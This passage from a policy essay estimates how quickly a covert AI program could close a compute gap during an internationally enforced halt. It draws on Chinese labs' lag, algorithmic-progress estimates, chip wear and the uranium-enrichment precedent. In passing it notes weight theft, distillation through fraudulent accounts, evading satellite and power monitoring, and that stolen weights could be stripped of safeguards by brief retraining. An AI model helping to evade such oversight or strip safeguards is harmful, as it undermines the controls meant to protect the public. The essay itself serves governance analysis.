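The frontier would stop rising, however, during Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s. If the pause lasted five years, a program that began it 30-fold behind could catch up by doubling its effective compute (raw compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) every year. One that began 1,000-fold behind would have to quadruple it every year. Much of the benefit of a rising frontier therefore depends on how far it rises before the pause.

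### What Chinese developers have achieved with less

Chinese AI companies offer the best available evidence on how much a shortage of compute holds back AI developers. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that the rest of the world had six times as much compute as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one.

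With *g* at 5, the formula turns these ratios into a lag of about 14 months. The observed lag seems to be shorter. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). In May, Anthropic put the gap at no less than several months. If the true lag was seven months, Chinese developers trailed by half as long as the formula predicts. A covert program that did equally well would trail by about one year instead of 2.1 years.

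There are good reasons to doubt that a covert developer could keep up with the frontier as well as Chinese companies do. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, about 1 million H100e, is in other countries, and Chinese companies rent it through the cloud. A covert developer that rented chips would have to explain itself to the cloud company. Chinese companies can also recruit at conferences and learn from millions of customers.

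Comparing only public models may also understate the American lead. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. Chinese models that are several months behind the best public models are even further behind these unreleased ones.

The Chinese achievement looks more impressive when we compare individual developers rather than national chip totals, because no Chinese company controls all of China's chips. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese startups have much less to spend. The ratio between individual developers may therefore be well above seven, and a ratio of 30 between the largest American developers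 and the smallest successful Chinese ones would not be surprising.

Anthropic believes that the United States could establish a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, foreign cloud access and the copying of American models. It cites a study in which stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. The formula converts an 11-fold ratio into 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. The match may be a coincidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors. But a covert program under a well-enforced halt would face conditions closer to those Anthropic describes than to today's, so the uncorrected formula may suit it better.

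### What narrows the gap without more chips

*Published methods* are the easiest help for a covert developer to get, because it could read the papers without leaving any trace. Chan describes how Chinese developers have used limited compute more efficiently, for example with models that activate only some of their weights for each token, and with number formats that take up less memory. DeepSeek reduced the compute needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and its competitor Z.ai adopted the same approach.

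Publishing a method may not shrink one developer's proportional lead over another. If the method triples what each can do with a chip, a developer with 30 times the compute is still 30 times ahead. But the method does bring the hidden program closer to any fixed level of capability, such as a frozen frontier or the level at which AI becomes dangerous. For this reason 2001zhaozhao, another participant in the discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, thinks Plan A's pause cannot last as long as planned. Frontier models need less compute than people had assumed, and Plan A would make developers publish how to reduce it further.

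Defenders of Plan A have two replies. One commenter on the scenario claims, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so small programs benefit less from it. The planners also intend to have regulators slow the research. According to another commenter, one of the planners accepted in an interview that the slowdown must come mostly from regulation, not publication. Regulating research may be hard in practice. A critic imagines an Indian company whose paper is too vague for anyone to reproduce its method, while overworked regulators take months to respond. A paper that vague would at least be less useful to a covert program.

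*Open-weight models*, whose developers let anyone download the weights, save a covert program an entire training run. These models are already quite capable. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so covert developers would still have the best existing open models after a halt. They could use their compute to improve one of these instead of training a new model from scratch. Whether they got better open models later would depend on whether the halt allowed new releases. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

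*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Chan considers the practice serious but thinks it improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers have also published real innovations. Anthropic also says that distillation requires a minimum amount of compute.

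Distillation also exposes a covert program to a new risk of detection, because a customer who asked a legal model enough questions to train a rival would stand out to the provider monitoring it. A developer can use distillation to approach the legal frontier, but a legal model offers few examples of abilities it lacks, so the program would need its own experiments and reinforcement learning to pass the frontier.

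Stealing a frontier model's weights would close the gap at once. Nesov guesses that a Claude Opus model has about 3.6 trillion weights. If so, it would fill 3.6 terabytes at one byte per weight, and about 45 H100s would have enough memory to run it. A thief would not need to repeat the training or know how the developer did it, and could remove the safeguards with a little further training. Developers' internal models would be the most valuable target because they can be well ahead of anything on sale.

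Stealing a model also risks exposure, particularly if it takes an insider. If the halt lets the legal frontier keep rising, the stolen model becomes outdated, and the program eventually has to steal another or fall behind. If the halt freezes the frontier, one theft removes the whole lag, and the program can use all its chips to go beyond it.

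## How the limit weakens as compute gets cheaper

A covert program can become more capable without getting any bigger, because chips and training methods keep improving. What it can achieve in a year is roughly

E = S × h × a,

where S is the largest size it can safely reach, h is hardware performance per unit of size, and a is algorithmic efficiency. Detection limits only S. If h and a grow by factors of g₁ and g₂ each year, a program that starts R times behind a frozen legal frontier catches up in

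T = ln R / (ln g₁ + ln g₂) years.

### Chips, dollars and watts

A state that hid chips before a halt and cannot get more benefits only from better algorithms. A private group with a fixed budget also benefits as chips get cheaper. A state that can still get new chips, but can hide only a limited amount of electricity use, benefits from chips that do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year performance per dollar rises 1.3-fold, performance per watt rises 1.6-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold.

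The table applies the formula to the 30-fold gap that the Plan A planners expect, at that threefold rate, a slower rate and a faster rate.

| What limits the program | Yearly hardware gain | Years to close the gap if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | If threefold | If tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed stock of chips | None | 8.4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| A fixed budget | 1.3-fold | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
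| A fixed power supply | 1.6-fold | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Better chips matter most when algorithms improve slowly. They also let more compute fit into a site that satellites would miss. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s. If chips improved 1.6-fold a year, the same site would hold the equivalent of 105,000 H100s after five years.

Recent progress looks slower. Power use fell from 1.2 kilowatts for the H100 to 0.84 per H100e at Colossus 2 over about three years, so computing power per kilowatt grew by about 13 percent a year. At that rate, the same site would hold only 18,000 H100e after five years. Part of the difference may come from new, shorter number formats, which speed up training in ways that a count in H100e can leave out.

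### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, describes the trend as a halving of the required compute about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

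Later estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined the cost of running models, not of training them. It found that the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, with algorithms accounting for about threefold. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses tenfold, including post-training and better data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) settles on 20-fold rather than the 60-fold in its title.

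At the low end of estimates, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that gains from algorithmic progress depend heavily on how much compute a developer uses. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarize that result as gains of 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones.

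| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to close a 30-fold gap with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5-fold | 8.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs | 2.5-fold | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1.5 |
| MIRI | 20-fold (80% interval 2 to 200) | 1.1 |

MIRI's figure is for catching up to a capability that another developer has already reached. For each score on an index of ten tests, the analysis fitted a line through the successive records for the least compute needed to reach that score. The median line fell 16-fold a year, but the rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

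In an online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable. Newer models may also look efficient because developers tune them to the tests, or because they use more compute on each answer. The critic still thought a threefold rate was too low an estimate of catch-up progress. In one comparison, a model from Alibaba's Qwen series, using about a tenth of the training compute, outperformed another 7.5 months older.

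While a hidden program is behind, the fast catch-up rate is the better guide, because the program can learn from better models that already exist. Once it draws level, the slower rates for the frontier are a better guide. The rate also depends on the skill. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts it at roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on tests of language and knowledge, but above tenfold in mathematics and coding. Coding is the more useful of these to a program that plans to use AI for its research.

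Some of this progress would be hard to copy in secret. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older, but their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain such a large gain. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of it. Surge AI, which sells such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in a year. A covert developer that bought data on that scale would have to trust its suppliers to keep quiet. If it generated the data itself, that would take up time on its own chips.

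### Whether progress would continue under a halt

All these rates come from years when developers bought more chips and hired more researchers. A halt would end that growth, at least for the hidden program.

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much of this progress came from scale by removing well-known improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total. With others from the literature, the reduction was still under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

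They attribute most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grows with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A covert program with 500,000 H100e could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 180 days. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸, so the program would get the full benefit of the transformer from the start. But with a fixed stock of chips, it would miss the gains that come from growing. For example, models that activate only some of their weights for each token seem to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs as they get larger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two. The program would gain that factor only once.

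New methods may also be harder to find without large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. But they extrapolated from small experiments to runs at least 10,000 times as large, and did not test better data or post-training.

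Fewer people would also be looking for new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of chips 3.3-fold. Suppose research effort tripled every year until the halt and then stayed level. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, a 30-fold gain takes 30 times as much research in total, which would take 26 years at the level effort, compared with 3.1 years on the old trend. If doubling the research quadruples efficiency, which fits a trend of ninefold yearly efficiency gains, the same 30-fold gain would take about four years instead of 1.5.

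A research ban would reduce research effort, and Scher guessed that criminal penalties would leave 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. At 10 percent, the two waits would be about 260 and 40 years. These figures don't account for lucky breakthroughs or, more importantly, AI systems that do research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or chips, which is roughly the position a hidden program would be in. They find that each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, and it has been rising. A program with fixed resources gradually slows down if the increase is below 15 percent, but if it rises above that, progress accelerates and a cap on the number of chips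 would give much less protection.

Even a program staffed by AI agents would need chips for experiments, which took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It is still unclear how much clever researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure this as inconclusive.

Hidden chips also wear out. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory, a rate of about 9 per 100 chips a year. Technicians could presumably fix some of these faults. With the five-year average life assumed earlier and no replacements, the stock shrinks by 18 percent a year, and algorithms have to improve by 22 percent a year to make up for the loss. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, closing a 30-fold gap would then take 17 years instead of 8.4.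 If they improve threefold a year, wear adds only about eight months.

Chip wear and reduced research could therefore preserve most of the gap for a decade or more if algorithms improve slowly. But if algorithms keep improving threefold or more each year, neither chip wear nor the loss of new chips makes much difference.

### The precedent of uranium enrichment

Nuclear inspectors have already seen an important signature fade. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90 percent. The United States first enriched uranium on a large scale partly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Each barrier separates so little that the gas must pass through thousands of them. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about 800 meters long, the largest building in the world at the time.

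Centrifuges, which separate the gas by spinning it, need far less space and power than diffusion plants. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment, and a modern centrifuge plant takes about 50. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. Doing that in a year requires an average of 1.4 megawatts by diffusion but 29 kilowatts by centrifuge, slightly more than 16 H100s and their cooling draw.

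During the Cold War, American analysts estimated Soviet uranium production partly from the electricity that reached the diffusion plants. In 1958, they used a magazine photograph of the Urals power grid's control room to help work out much of the grid. Centrifuges made that kind of analysis much less useful. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists about 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world.

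Detection came to depend more on suppliers and informers, as the exposure of Natanz showed. In 2003, Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons program two months later. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so losing one signature did not make control impossible.

AI could be harder to control than uranium enrichment for two reasons. First, enrichment took several decades to become 50 times as energy-efficient, while AI algorithms would become 50 times as efficient in 3.6 years if they improved threefold a year. Second, a country that wants centrifuges has to make or buy thousands of precise machines, while a better training method can fit in a short document. AI chips are more like centrifuges, since few companies can make them and buyers leave records.

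### Ways to slow the erosion

*Controlling chip factories* keeps new hardware away from a hidden program. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any factory that inspectors could not monitor would stop production. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly output at enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. The draft also bans research on more efficient AI chips, since these would make a data center easier to hide. Scher and colleagues considered banning all new AI chips, which would reduce the risk of smuggling but would also forgo the benefits of using those chips for permitted purposes.

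If algorithms improve threefold a year, a program limited by power needs 2.2 years to close a 30-fold gap with access to better chips and 3.1 years without it. If they improve 1.5-fold a year, it needs 3.9 years with access and 8.4 years without. Chip controls therefore add about five times as much delay (4.5 years instead of 0.9) when governments also slow research to the lower rate.

*Restricting research* targets the faster cause of the limit's weakening, but it is politically harder. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. Their draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train, along with work on training outside monitored facilities. It would still allow specialized research, such as drug discovery. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default,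 even if a private citizen had produced it. Governments could start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Developers working legally would still know methods that a covert program could use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways this knowledge can leak, including casual conversations and screens that others can see. The strongest protection they describe divides projects into isolated compartments and restricts researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions would slow permitted research too, and might require government help.

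A single discovery could also take years off the delay that the limit imposes. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would shrink a 30-fold gap to about fourfold, and a program improving 1.5-fold a year could then close it in 3.5 years instead of 8.4. Scher and colleagues worry especially about such jumps because they may come with little warning, while steady progress would give governments time to react.

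*Lowering the thresholds* is meant to keep pace with improving algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the registration threshold would have to fall from 16 H100e to a single H100 in two and a half years. After about four years it would reach a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has roughly a sixth of an H100's speed. In an emergency, MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body lower thresholds immediately for up to 30 days, after which the governing council must approve the change. Officials could test models from permitted training runs to help them judge when a change was needed.

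Enforcement gets harder as the threshold for cluster size falls. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A lower threshold would also cover universities, small businesses and eventually people who play video games. Inspectors would have to enter more homes and offices, with a smaller chance of finding a covert cluster.

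A planned end date for the halt would limit how long a hidden program has to catch up. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, five years of progress would reduce a 30-fold gap to about fourfold. If they improve threefold a year, the program would catch up in less than five years. An end date would also make cheating less attractive, because a lead is worth less if everyone may soon resume. But companies would prepare for the restart, perhaps by stockpiling chips, and the dangers that led to the halt might remain.

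Scher and colleagues prefer to continue the halt until AI safety research has succeeded for years and governments have dealt with other dangers, such as misuse. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but doubt it would be enough. Their position depends on the research ban, because with threefold yearly progress the size limit would stop working within a few years, while the open-ended halt was still in force.

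### When ordinary hardware is enough

The most serious objection to an open-ended halt is that it fails once a university laboratory has enough hardware to train dangerous AI. Power records, satellites and chip registers would then reveal very little, and far more people could cheat.

Nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI requires, so recent models serve as a reference point. As calculated earlier, 16,000 H100e could match the training compute of most 2026 Claude models in 180 days. The table shows when smaller systems could produce an equally capable model in the same time, if algorithms kept improving at a constant rate.

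| Hardware | Reduction in compute needed | Years at 1.5-fold a year | Years at threefold | Years at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 16-fold | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 H100e, a university cluster | 160-fold | 12.5 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 H100e, MIRI's registration threshold | 1,000-fold | 17 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| One high-end gaming card | 96,000-fold | 28 | 10.4 | 5.0 |

The lower rows are the least certain. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithms improve more slowly for small training runs than for large ones, so progress should slow as the hardware shrinks. Small machines also have too little memory for large models. But Scher and colleagues observe that people learn from far less data than current AI systems do, which suggests much more efficient methods exist. Approaches other than today's neural networks might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

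Even as compute gets cheaper, developers with the most compute could stay ahead, which Scher and Thiergart call the "performance effect". If the main danger is that a covert program will overtake everyone else, governments could therefore concentrate on the largest clusters. That would not help against a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, such as AI that can help a novice make a biological weapon.

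Governments could try to monitor consumer hardware. Scher and Thiergart think informers or intelligence services would probably notice a large effort to pool gaming cards, but a single owner would need no accomplices. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring personal computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable. They also expect leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a covert project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.
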